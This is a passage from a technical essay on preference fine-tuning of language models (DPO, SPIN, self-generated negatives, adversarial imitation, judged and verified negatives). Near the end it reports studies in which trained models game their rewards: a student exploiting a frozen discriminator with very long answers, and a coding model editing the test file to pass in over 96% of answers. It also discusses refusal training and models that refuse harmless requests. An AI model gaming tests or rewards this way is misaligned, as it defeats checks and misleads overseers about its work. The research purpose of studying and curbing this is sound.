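| Won and colleagues, synthetic test | Reference distribution | Designed distribution | Source | All of the learning |
| Delta learning with small models | Small model | Smaller model | Source | Decisive |

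A model's own fresh samples add nothing to the average first update. In online DPO the rejected responses are such samples, so only the chosen responses contribute at the first step. In Won and colleagues' setup the chosen responses come from the model, so only the rejected ones contribute. In delta learning both contribute. Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the chosen response dominates therefore applies to certain kinds of pairs, not to DPO in general.

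If a judge picks the best of several samples from the model, the first step is again close to SFT. Suppose the winner of six fresh samples is the chosen response and a random loser is the rejected one. The average gradients of all six add up to zero, so those of the five losers add up to minus the winner's. Rejecting a random loser therefore adds a fifth of the winner's average gradient, which makes the total exactly 1.2 times the average SFT gradient on the winner. This holds only roughly for the Llama experiment with MC-PO, which mixed sampling temperatures. The judge influences the step through its choice of winner. This may be why Khaki and colleagues found, as Pan and colleagues recount, that rejecting a random loser worked about as well as rejecting the worst one.

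In the quality-tier experiment, neither response had to come from the model, so the first training update gives both equal weight. The chosen response may still have mattered more, because a rejected response can lose only the probability it already has. If the model gives an answer one time in a thousand, rejecting it can lower its probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, while choosing it could raise its probability to nearly 100%. Rejecting one answer also affects similar ones, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. But we still expect a rejected response to matter more if the model often writes something like it.

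Another experiment by Pan and colleagues supports this. For 10% of the prompts, they had the starting model write eight answers and, in the pair, used the one with the highest reward score. With the best chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger change than varying the rejected responses produced in the quality-tier experiment. With weaker chosen responses, it rose by only one or two points. Using 20% instead of 10% brought no further gain, and TruthfulQA fell by about two points.

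Some of the improvement could come from higher-scoring chosen responses rather than from the new rejected ones. Pan and colleagues say that the chosen responses stayed the same, but their published algorithm makes the model's answer the chosen response whenever it scores higher than the original.

How the responses were labeled matters most for hard negatives. In the MC-PO experiments, a ranking or a judge had already placed the chosen response above every candidate. When the labels only record whether a response came from the demonstrations or the model, nobody has checked that the model's response is worse. A high implicit reward means that training has made a response more probable, often because it resembles the demonstrations, so the hardest negatives may be the responses that imitate the demonstrations best.

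In the toy case, choosing the rejected response by implicit reward can reverse the training. After one full SFT-sized step, the model is at about (0.39, 0.32, 0.29), and C has the highest implicit reward. If we draw five fresh samples and always reject the one with the highest implicit reward, we reject C 82% of the time. The demonstrator gives C only 50% of the time, so the average push is about (+0.19, +0.13, −0.32), which lowers C. Rejecting one of the five at random would on average give the SFT push, (−0.19, −0.02, +0.21), which still raises C.

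## What comparisons can reveal that demonstrations cannot

Developers learn something new about what people want when a judge checks that the rejected response is worse than the chosen one, but not when a response is labeled as rejected only because the model generated it. This is true whatever the loss, the value of β or the age of the negatives.

### Why source-labelled pairs add no information

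Let W be what people want, which the developer doesn't know. Let D be all the data used to train the model, including the demonstrations and the pretraining text. Training computes the model from D and random numbers, such as those that set the order of the examples. Sampling computes the rejected response from the model and more random numbers. The developer knows the label in advance, because the demonstration is always the chosen response.

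The random numbers have no connection to W. Given D, the chance of drawing any particular sample is therefore the same whatever people want. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes our beliefs about W only if it is more probable under some possibilities for W than under others. A self-generated negative never is, so

I(W; D, pair) = I(W; D),

where I is the amount of information, in bits, that the data contain about W. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that no calculation on a set of data can increase the information it contains about something else.

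D must include the pretraining text, because the model's samples may contain facts that appear in no demonstration. The model already had those facts, so they are not new information. A response from a different model can add information, and so can knowing that one source is better than another. The weak pairs in delta learning rely on this knowledge about sources.

The toy case, with the model at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the demonstrator at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), shows the difference between the two kinds of label. Suppose we keep the same pairs but change who labels them. Leaving out the factor β/2, the average first DPO push on the logits is:

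| Labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Judge who ranks C above B above A | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Judge who ranks A above B above C | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Source labels push the model towards C even when people prefer A, while the judges' labels push it towards whichever is better.

A judge's label comparing two samples adds at most one bit of information, and only if both verdicts were equally likely beforehand and the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose C is equally likely to be three reward points better or three points worse than A, and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. One label then gives 0.72 bits about which sample is better. If the difference is only one point, the judge errs more than a quarter of the time and the label gives 0.16 bits.

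A demonstration can contain far more information than the one bit in a comparison, because it picks out one response from a vast number. But a comparison can settle a question that the demonstrations leave open, such as whether the demonstrator's most common answer is correct or a popular misconception. To settle it, the judge has to know something that isn't in D. A judge who shares the misconception can't correct it, and a reward model trained on comparisons in D only reproduces what they contain.

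### Using the same information better

The data-processing inequality doesn't account for how hard information is to use. The clues in a Sudoku determine the solution, but filling in a few more squares makes it easier to find. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* when they ask why training on a model's own samples often works better than the theory suggests.

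The comparison is between two ways of learning from judged pairs. Offline training applies DPO directly to a fixed set of pairs. Online training fits a separate reward model to the same pairs, uses it to label fresh samples from the language model, and trains on those samples without any additional human judgments.

The first result is that the two methods have the same solution under ideal conditions. Suppose the reward models and the language models can represent the same reward functions, so that every reward model has the form r = log π for some language model π. Both methods then find the same r, because they fit the same Bradley-Terry likelihood to the same pairs. In the simplest version of the theorem, reinforcement learning maximises r plus a bonus for varied output, and its solution is e^r / Z. Since r = log π, this solution is π, the model that offline training already found.

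The theorem assumes that both methods find the exact optimum. The version with a reference model also assumes that the language model can represent the best solution. Swamy and colleagues also prove that a version of SPIN with fresh samples and a linear loss is identical to SFT.

Their experiments contradict the first equivalence. They trained models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts, with the same DPO loss and settings for both methods. For online training, they drew 25 samples per prompt and used the reward model's favourite as the chosen response and its least favourite as the rejected one. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to one written by a person:

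| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO after SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO after SFT took the same number of training steps as offline DPO but scored about six points higher on both models. Several explanations for this gap did not fit the results of further experiments. If additional samples made the optimum easier to find, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the number with extra prompts barely changed the win rate. An online stage also still improved on offline DPO when all the reward model's pairs came from the SFT model, so the advantage did not depend on a varied set of pairs.

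Swamy and colleagues think online training does better because checking an answer is often easier than writing one. In their example of a maze, judging a route only requires knowing that reaching the goal without passing through a wall is better than anything else, while walking it requires knowing which way to turn at every point. If a network learns simple functions from less data, it may learn to judge summaries from a set of comparisons too small to teach it to write them well. Reinforcement learning then uses the learned judge to train the writer, which takes more computation but no more data.

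On this account, online training searches only among language models that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all language models. Online training's advantage comes from assuming that a simple reward explains people's preferences. This assumption doesn't come from the comparisons, and it helps only where it is roughly true.

Two findings support the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of its size. Reward models that scored a whole response also predicted held-out preferences better than models that summed token log-probabilities, as DPO does. Both kinds started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same preference pairs.

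Swamy and colleagues then tried tasks where checking an answer should be no easier than writing one. When the 1.4B model wrote two-word summaries, online training after offline DPO added only 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for ordinary summaries. The gain from offline DPO itself fell by about a third, from 23.5 points to 15.6, so having less room for improvement does not fully explain the smaller online gain.

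In the other test, the reward was the summary's overlap with a human-written reference summary that the model was not given. Online training lowered the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while another epoch of offline DPO raised it to 0.358. This is weaker evidence for the explanation, because a reward model without access to the reference summary may be too inaccurate to help with any task.

The explanation gives little support to SPIN, even though SPIN also trains on the model's own samples. SPIN scores a response by the change in the model's own log-probability, so it doesn't train a separate, simpler classifier to score responses. Training one to distinguish demonstrations from samples, and then using reinforcement learning, might help, but the classifier would still get all its information from the demonstrations and the model.

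### How much truthful labels speed up learning

Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, calculated how much labels help a learner who already has the samples. One of their examples is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one and an unknown mean. The learner draws n pairs of numbers and, for each pair, finds out which number is more probable under the true curve.

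The more probable number is the one closer to the mean, so each label shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. Together, the labels place the mean between the nearest midpoint below it and the nearest one above it. As the number of pairs n grows, this interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the error from averaging the samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 pairs, the typical error is about 0.07 for the average and about 0.013 for the middle of the interval. With 10,000 pairs, the errors are about 0.007 and 0.00013. Jourdan and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

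This speed-up requires a judge who never errs. If the judge makes mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model, the estimation error goes back to shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, and for the bell curve the labels reduce the variance by only about 15%. In simulations, the method that used noisy labels did worse than using the samples alone. Even with perfect labels, minimising a logistic loss, as DPO does, gives only the slower rate. The faster rate requires a method that rules out every value that contradicts a label.

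Truthful labels can also be useless. An exponential distribution gives smaller numbers a higher density whatever its unknown parameter is, so the learner can predict every label before seeing it, just as a developer can predict every source label.

The results are for continuous distributions, but a language model chooses among discrete tokens. If the toy demonstrator gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, perfect labels show that C is more probable than B, and B more probable than A. Knowing this order rules out five sixths of the possible distributions, but further labels then add nothing. Jourdan and colleagues expect similarly diminishing gains when there are few possible outcomes, and leave the general discrete case open.

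Their main examples also define the better response as the one the true distribution gives more often. The labels therefore help the learner imitate that distribution faster, but unlike a human judge's labels, they cannot reveal mistakes in it.

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) shows that a truthful "good" or "bad" label on each single sample can also give the 1/n rate, so the speed-up does not depend on comparing two responses. For the exponential distribution, labels that mark a sample as good when its density exceeds a fixed threshold are informative, even though comparisons are not. The paper also gives an example where comparisons are more informative, so neither kind of feedback is always better.

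### Which rewards the data can tell apart

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked what a learner still could not know with unlimited data. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they would produce exactly the same data. The answer depends on how the demonstrator or judge behaves. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3:

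| Source of data | What unlimited data reveal |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator who always gives the best answer | C is the best |
| Demonstrator who gives each answer in proportion to e^r | The differences in reward |
| Judge who never errs | C is better than B, and B is better than A |
| Judge who errs according to the Bradley-Terry model | The differences in reward |

A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, because how often the judge errs depends on how far apart the rewards are. A Bradley-Terry judge picks C over B 88% of the time if C is two points better, and 73% of the time if C is one point better. A perfect judge picks C every time in both cases. To infer the gap from the judge's choices, the learner must see the same comparison many times and know exactly how the judge's mistakes depend on the rewards.

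This is consistent with the result that perfect labels speed up learning for the bell curve, where only one number was unknown and the order of enough pairs determined it. Here every response can have any reward, so the order leaves the size of the differences unknown. The size matters in RLHF because training weighs a gain in reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

In the toy case, demonstrations can be as informative as comparisons if the demonstrator gives each answer with probability proportional to e^r. In tasks with several steps, comparisons can reveal more, because this demonstrator's answers don't show how the reward is spread over the steps, while noisy comparisons of arbitrary parts of a task can.

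Comparisons are probably most useful in practice when we are wrong about how demonstrators behave. If a demonstrator gives C half the time because of a misconception, a learner that treats frequent answers as good will give C a high reward, and more demonstrations will only make it more confident. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators rarely fit the assumed models and that their theorems do not cover this mismatch.

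They also prove a counterpart to the data-processing argument. Anything computed from a data source leaves at least as many reward functions indistinguishable as the source does. So if demonstrations can't distinguish two reward functions, neither can a model trained only on those demonstrations, nor can samples from that model. Combining two sources helps if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot.

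### Ranked demonstrations in games

Two methods from 2019 let us compare judged rankings with automatic ones. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX fits a reward function to the rankings with a Bradley-Terry loss, then trains an agent to maximise that reward.

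For each of eight Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations by a partly trained agent, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration and 13 for an imitation method. In Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have done worse.

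Ranking 12 demonstrations provides at most 29 bits of information, since there are about 479 million possible orders. T-REX also needed 50 million frames of practice in each game, but without the true score, the agent could learn only how the game works from this practice, not what counts as playing well. A small amount of information about quality can therefore take an agent well past its demonstrators.

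T-REX did not need perfect rankings. In a simulated robot task, it coped with about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. Online workers' comparisons of the Atari demonstrations were between 63% and 88% accurate, depending on the game, and T-REX trained on them still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then replaced the supplied rankings with automatic ones. Their method, D-REX, first trains an agent to imitate the demonstrations, the equivalent of SFT. It then makes the agent act at random some fraction of the time and ranks its attempts from least to most random. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. In Beam Rider, it scored 7,220 against the best demonstration's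 2,216, but in Pong it scored −9.5 against 14.

Brown and colleagues say that D-REX needs no extra supervision or side information. By the data-processing argument, the ranked attempts contain nothing new about what people want, because the computer generates them from the demonstrations and random numbers. The additional information comes from assuming that the demonstrations are better than random play and that more noise makes the agent worse.

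Two games could look the same and have the same demonstrations, while one rewards skilful play and the other rewards random movement. D-REX would produce the same ranking for both, and the ranking would be wrong for the second, because D-REX assumes that performance gets worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues checked this assumption against the true scores and found that performance did fall almost steadily with more noise. The assumption was therefore a good one for these tasks, but the demonstrations alone could not have shown that.

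Brown and colleagues also proved that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison that agrees with the real reward halves the remaining uncertainty about it on average. This matches the limit of one bit per comparison, and seven such comparisons reduce the uncertainty by about 99%. The result doesn't apply directly to D-REX's rankings, which may be wrong about the real reward.

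Assuming that noise makes play worse can also exaggerate a demonstrator's habits. If the demonstrator makes the same mistake in every game, adding noise makes it less frequent, so D-REX may learn to reward the mistake. SPIN runs a similar risk when a small β moves the model past the demonstrator's behavior.

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) describes the noise assumption as an unhelpful bias and instead estimates how performance changes with noise. Its method outperformed D-REX by an average of 87.5% on three robot tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that performance on more complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases.

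### When the model's answer is better than the demonstration

SPIN's labels also rest on the assumption that the demonstration is better than the model's answer. The summarisation results show how often this can be false. If the human-written summaries had been the chosen responses in SPIN, and GPT-4o's verdicts are right, 26% to 31% of the labels would have been wrong for the SFT models, and 56% to 61% for the models after online DPO.

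These errors could be more harmful than the ones T-REX tolerated in the robot task. Brown and colleagues created those errors by swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking, so most of the wrongly ordered pairs were probably similar in quality. Labelling by source, however, marks the model's answer as rejected however much better it is than the demonstration.

Suppose that in the toy case A is the best answer and C the worst. The source label is then wrong in 55% of pairs and right in 16%, and the two responses are identical in the other 29%. On average, training still pushes the model towards C. With fresh negatives, this does no more harm on average than SFT on the same demonstrations, but it pulls a model that has surpassed its demonstrators back towards their level. Geng and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they trained an 8B model to prefer a weaker model's answers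 to its own. With stale negatives and a small β, training can make good answers rarer than they are among the demonstrations.

A developer can estimate the error rate by having a judge compare a random sample of the pairs without knowing which response is the demonstration. With 200 pairs, an estimate of about 26% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The developer needs to repeat the check as the model improves, because labels that were mostly right in the first round may be mostly wrong in a later one.

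## When rejecting the model's own outputs corrects what imitation leaves

If a demonstrator makes a mistake a fifth of the time, a model that imitates perfectly also makes it a fifth of the time. Rejecting fresh samples from the model does not help, because the resulting updates average to zero. But if a judge picks out the bad samples and training rejects only those, the model can end up making the mistake less often than the demonstrator.

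### What a judge adds to the update

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of each sampled response with a weight w. Over fresh samples, the average of w ∇ log π equals the covariance between w and ∇ log π, because ∇ log π averages to zero. Rejected samples therefore change the average update only if their weights are correlated with the gradient. Source labels, which reject every response the model wrote, give all samples the same weight and so contribute nothing on average. Old negatives, a low sampling temperature and DPO's sigmoid all make the effective weights unequal, but for reasons other than quality. A judge makes the weights depend on quality by giving bad answers a weight of one and good answers a weight of zero.

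Write P(bad) for the total probability that the model gives to answers the judge would call bad. Among rejected samples, a bad answer y appears with frequency π(y)/P(bad), so the average gradient is

Σ [ π(y) / P(bad) ] ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) / P(bad) = ∇P(bad) / P(bad) = ∇ log P(bad),

where the sums run over bad answers only. Training moves against this gradient and so lowers the total probability of the bad set. If the judge called every answer bad, P(bad) would always be one and the gradient would be zero, as it is for unfiltered samples.

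In the toy case, the model is at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the demonstrator is at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If A is the only bad answer, lowering its log-probability adds (−0.5, +0.3, +0.2) to the SFT push, for a total of (−0.8, +0.3, +0.5). Rejecting only answers that fail a unit test gives the same total. One full step lowers A's probability from 50% to 23%, while SFT alone lowers it to 39%.

The result of training depends on how the developer uses the judge. If the developer keeps sampling until each prompt has a bad answer to reject, the push in the toy case stays at (−0.8, +0.3, +0.5) until the DPO weights fade. A's probability falls towards zero, but the ratio of C to B keeps growing past the demonstrator's. If the developer samples once per prompt and skips the rejection when the answer is good, the extra push shrinks as bad answers become rarer. When this push is combined with SFT at equal strength,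 the toy model settles at about (0.106, 0.335, 0.559). It makes the mistake about half as often as the demonstrator and keeps the demonstrator's ratio of B to C.

### Training a model to refuse

Safety training often uses a stock refusal as the chosen response to dangerous requests. Suppose the model answers such a request with the stock refusal 20% of the time, a safe answer in its own words 30% of the time, and a harmful answer 50% of the time. SFT on the refusal pushes the three logits by (+0.8, −0.3, −0.5). Pairing the refusal with every fresh sample as the rejected response gives the same average push. Pairing it only with harmful samples gives (+1, 0, −1).

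| | Stock refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| One step, SFT or unfiltered negatives | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| Two steps, SFT or unfiltered negatives | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| One step, harmful negatives only | 53% | 29% | 18% |

Two SFT steps reduce the harmful answer about as much as one step with judged negatives, but they halve the share of safe answers. Unfiltered negatives include the model's own safe answers, so training penalizes them along with the harmful ones. Judged negatives don't change the safe answer's logit, although the stock refusal still becomes more likely relative to it.

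Filtering the negatives would not solve the separate problem of models that refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this problem to fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, which teaches the model to react to harmless wording in those requests. DPO can have the same problem, because every chosen response is a refusal. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found losses from safety DPO with 10,000 or more training examples, though the refusal rate of Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct stayed stable. To learn when not to refuse, a model probably also needs harmless requests with helpful answers as the chosen responses.

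A direct test of the difference in the table would change only whether a judge filters the rejected samples, keeping the same prompts and refusals. No published experiment on refusals seems to have done this. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT, SFT with written reasoning, and a preference method called ORPO on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. It found that the training method, as well as the data, changes how the model computes a refusal internally. But because it compared whole methods, it cannot isolate the effect of filtering.

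### Rejecting what the model used to say

Without a judge, a developer can still train a model away from its earlier behavior by rejecting samples from an earlier version. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled one answer per prompt from a small model before any fine-tuning. They briefly fine-tuned the model on answers from GPT-5-Chat, then ran DPO with GPT-5-Chat's answers as chosen and the old samples as rejected. They didn't filter the samples, so the average push is teacher minus original model, which differs from the SFT push even at the first DPO step.

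GPT-4o assigned the scores below, and 50 means the answers were rated as good as GPT-4o's own. The SFT scores come from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which used the same teacher and test.

| Source of rejected responses | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| Original model | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| New samples from step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
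| New samples from step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Small model from the other family | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately poor GPT-4o-mini answers | 47.7 | 46.9 |

Replacing the old samples with newer ones lowered the scores, and samples from step 200 brought the scores back to about the SFT level. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain that the newer answers are better, so they contrast less with the teacher's answers. A related explanation, based on the identity, is that negatives closer to the current model contribute less to the average update. But then resampling at step 200 should cause a smaller drop, because it leaves less training with new negatives, so something else must also matter. The differences are one or two points and have no error bars.

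The method relies on the teacher's answer nearly always being better than the student's. Chen, Wang and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for students with around 72 billion parameters or more. Old negatives can also push the model past the demonstrator, as they do in any DPO run with a small β.

### When the model cannot match the demonstrator

So far the toy model could represent any distribution. Suppose instead that it can only choose an answer by tossing a coin with adjustable bias twice, giving A for no heads, B for one head and C for two. The demonstrator gives A and C 49% of the time each, and B, a poor compromise between them, 2% of the time. Maximum likelihood makes the coin fair, so the model gives B half the time.

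This tendency to cover every common kind of answer, or mode, is called mode covering. Minimising KL(model‖demonstrator) is mode seeking. Here it would make the coin land heads about 98% of the time (or tails, by symmetry). If it favours heads, the model would give C 95% of the time and B only 5%, but would almost never give A.

When the model's own fresh samples are rejected, the average update is still the SFT update, however limited the model is, because the identity depends only on the model's probabilities adding to one. Training therefore stays mode covering rather than becoming mode seeking, and the coin still becomes fair.

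A generative adversarial network can behave differently. Its discriminator learns to tell data from generated samples, and its generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as data. Ho and Ermon applied this idea to imitation learning in 2016 (Arenz and Neumann, 2020, *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*). Their agent earns a reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Because each sample gets its own reward, the average update need not match SFT's.

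Goodfellow, whose proof connects self-contrastive estimation with maximum likelihood, also showed that this game does not have the same connection. The generator's average update is the average of reward × ∇ log π over its samples. For this to equal the maximum likelihood gradient, the reward must be the density ratio of demonstrator to generator, apart from a constant. In the original game, the reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that a sample is real. With the best possible discriminator, this reward equals log(1 + ratio). In the toy case with separate logits, the rewards and average pushes are:

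| Reward | A | B | C | Average push on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (maximum likelihood) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 | (−0.30, 0, +0.30) |
| log(1 + ratio) (original game) | 0.34 | 0.69 | 1.25 | (−0.15, +0.02, +0.13) |
| log ratio (mode seeking) | −0.92 | 0 | +0.92 | (−0.32, +0.08, +0.24) |

Goodfellow concludes that no discriminator can make the generator's gradient match maximum likelihood, but the proof covers only discriminators that play the game optimally. A discriminator that gave each sample a probability of e^(−r) of being fake, where r is the sample's probability under the data divided by its probability under the generator, would restore the likelihood gradient. It would no longer be estimating where the sample came from, though. Using r itself as the reward is also possible, but very noisy, because a poor generator rarely produces anything like the data, and those rare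 samples dominate the average.

### Adversarial imitation of language models

Ye and colleagues propose generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a student model by reinforcement learning against a discriminator that compares the student's answers with a teacher's. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the best discriminator score is again the log density ratio. Reinforcement learning on that score corresponds to the last row of the table, so GAD is mode seeking.

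Ye and colleagues trained five students with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts answered by GPT-5-Chat. On four test sets, GAD beat SFT in all 20 comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.2 points on a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The SFT student shared more short phrases with the teacher but scored lower. In a separate toy experiment, the teacher's distribution over ten outputs had several peaks, while the student's could have only one. SFT spread the student's probability across all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on a peak it could reach.

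Only the toy experiment isolates mode seeking. In the main experiments, Ye and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score, which can overstate the performance of a method whose scores fluctuate more. The discriminator also has to keep training. When they froze it, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps and produced answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on two students with three judges. GAD's average lead over SFT ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points. They then filled half of each discriminator batch with the student's earlier answers, while still rewarding only new ones, and this raised scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. Old negatives give the discriminator a steadier task, but they also change the reward, which would still push a student that already matched the teacher away from its past answers. The effect is probably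 small here, because the stored answers go back only about 16 steps.

Adversarial imitation may help more when demonstrations leave out the reasoning. In *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), the model reasons before it answers, but the experts supply only answers. Computing the probability of an answer would mean summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are too many to sum. RARO, the paper's method, instead trains a critic to pick the expert's answer when shown it alongside the model's, and rewards the model when the critic picks wrongly or declares a tie.

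RARO beat the best method that did not use a checker by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and by 8.2 on mathematics problems. In poetry, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher. The methods it beat included SFT and three rounds of DPO with expert answers as the chosen responses and the model's own as the rejected ones. The labels in these pairs identify the source of each answer, so all the outside evidence about what people want still comes from the experts. But reinforcement learning can search for reasoning that leads to expert-like answers, which SFT on the answers alone does not do. On the puzzle, the critic can also check an answer much more easily than the model can find one.

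### Learning from answers that a judge has marked

Rejecting bad answers has a clearer benefit when the labels come from judging the responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separately studied two techniques, sampling from the current model and pushing down rejected responses. In some of its tasks, the reward depended only on a response's length, so the true reward was known. In one of these, shorter was always better, so the starting model rarely gave the best responses. DPO clearly did better than running SFT on the preferred responses, and updating on fresher samples also helped. In another task, the best length was the average one, and neither technique made much difference.

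They found that DPO had the same advantage over SFT on two ordinary preference datasets labeled by a reward model. In the tasks where the best responses were rare, DPO on fresh samples ranked by a reward model did even better. Training against rejected responses therefore seems most useful when the model has to move far from its current behavior.

Tajwar and colleagues explain both ingredients as forms of mode seeking. But for methods such as DPO, they prove only that, with suitable data, pushing down rejected responses widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses faster. This result does not show that DPO minimises KL(model‖demonstrator), and it does not apply to unfiltered fresh negatives, because their average push is zero.

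Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and trained models only on answers that a checker had marked wrong. They took 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, sampled eight answers to each, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several ways. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one attempt was correct:

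| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Raise correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Lower wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Lowering the probability of wrong answers, without any positive examples, achieved most of the gain from standard reinforcement learning (76.6 on MATH with one attempt). It also kept the model's answers varied. Training on correct answers alone made the model less likely to solve a problem in 256 attempts than it had been before training. The AIME results are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so a difference of 6.6 points is only two problems.

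This contrast is puzzling because Zhu and colleagues' two objectives are the same apart from a constant. One maximises the total probability of correct answers and the other minimises the total probability of wrong ones, and the two totals add to one. In the toy case where A is wrong, raising B and C in proportion to how often the model samples them pushes the logits of A, B and C by (−0.25, +0.15, +0.10). Lowering A in proportion to how often the model samples it gives the same push.

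The difference must therefore come from how training departs from that average. Raising the probability of a sampled B lowers that of C, although C is also correct, while lowering the probability of a sampled A raises both. With eight samples per problem and several updates per batch, training on correct answers can repeatedly favour the few that were sampled. Zhu and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for single tokens and report much less variety in the model trained on correct answers. Judged negatives may therefore be valuable partly because their random errors do less damage.

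### When the judge misses a fault

Lowering the probability of one bad answer raises the others in proportion to the probability they already have. Suppose A is an error the checker catches, B is correct and C is an error the checker misses. One full step of lowering A changes the toy model's probabilities for A, B and C from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.32, 0.43, 0.26). The correct answer gains the most, but the undetected error also becomes more likely. In a real network, shared parameters can shift the probability to different outputs instead, as in likelihood displacement.

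*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that in reinforcement learning with a checker, the objective depends only on how often the checker accepts an answer, so it does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that pass. If a judge wrongly rejects good answers, training lowers the probability of those answers.

Demonstrations can correct some of these errors. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied a checker's reward by a discriminator's estimate of how likely the answer was to have come from the demonstrations. In one task, a model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code but could also pass by editing the test file. When they trained with SFT and then with the checker's reward, the model cheated in more than 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty. Adding the discriminator cut this to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to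 60%.

In a second task, fixing bugs in programs, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as a person's. Training with the discriminator alone led to small edits but did not improve accuracy. The model needed the checker to learn correctness, even though the human fixes included many correct programs.

The discriminator could discourage cheating because only 10% of the demonstrations cheated. Suppose half of the model's passing answers cheat and the discriminator uses only whether an answer cheats. The best discriminator then gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, of being a demonstration, and an honest answer 64%. If half of the demonstrations had also cheated, both probabilities would be 50% and the reward would no longer favour honest answers.
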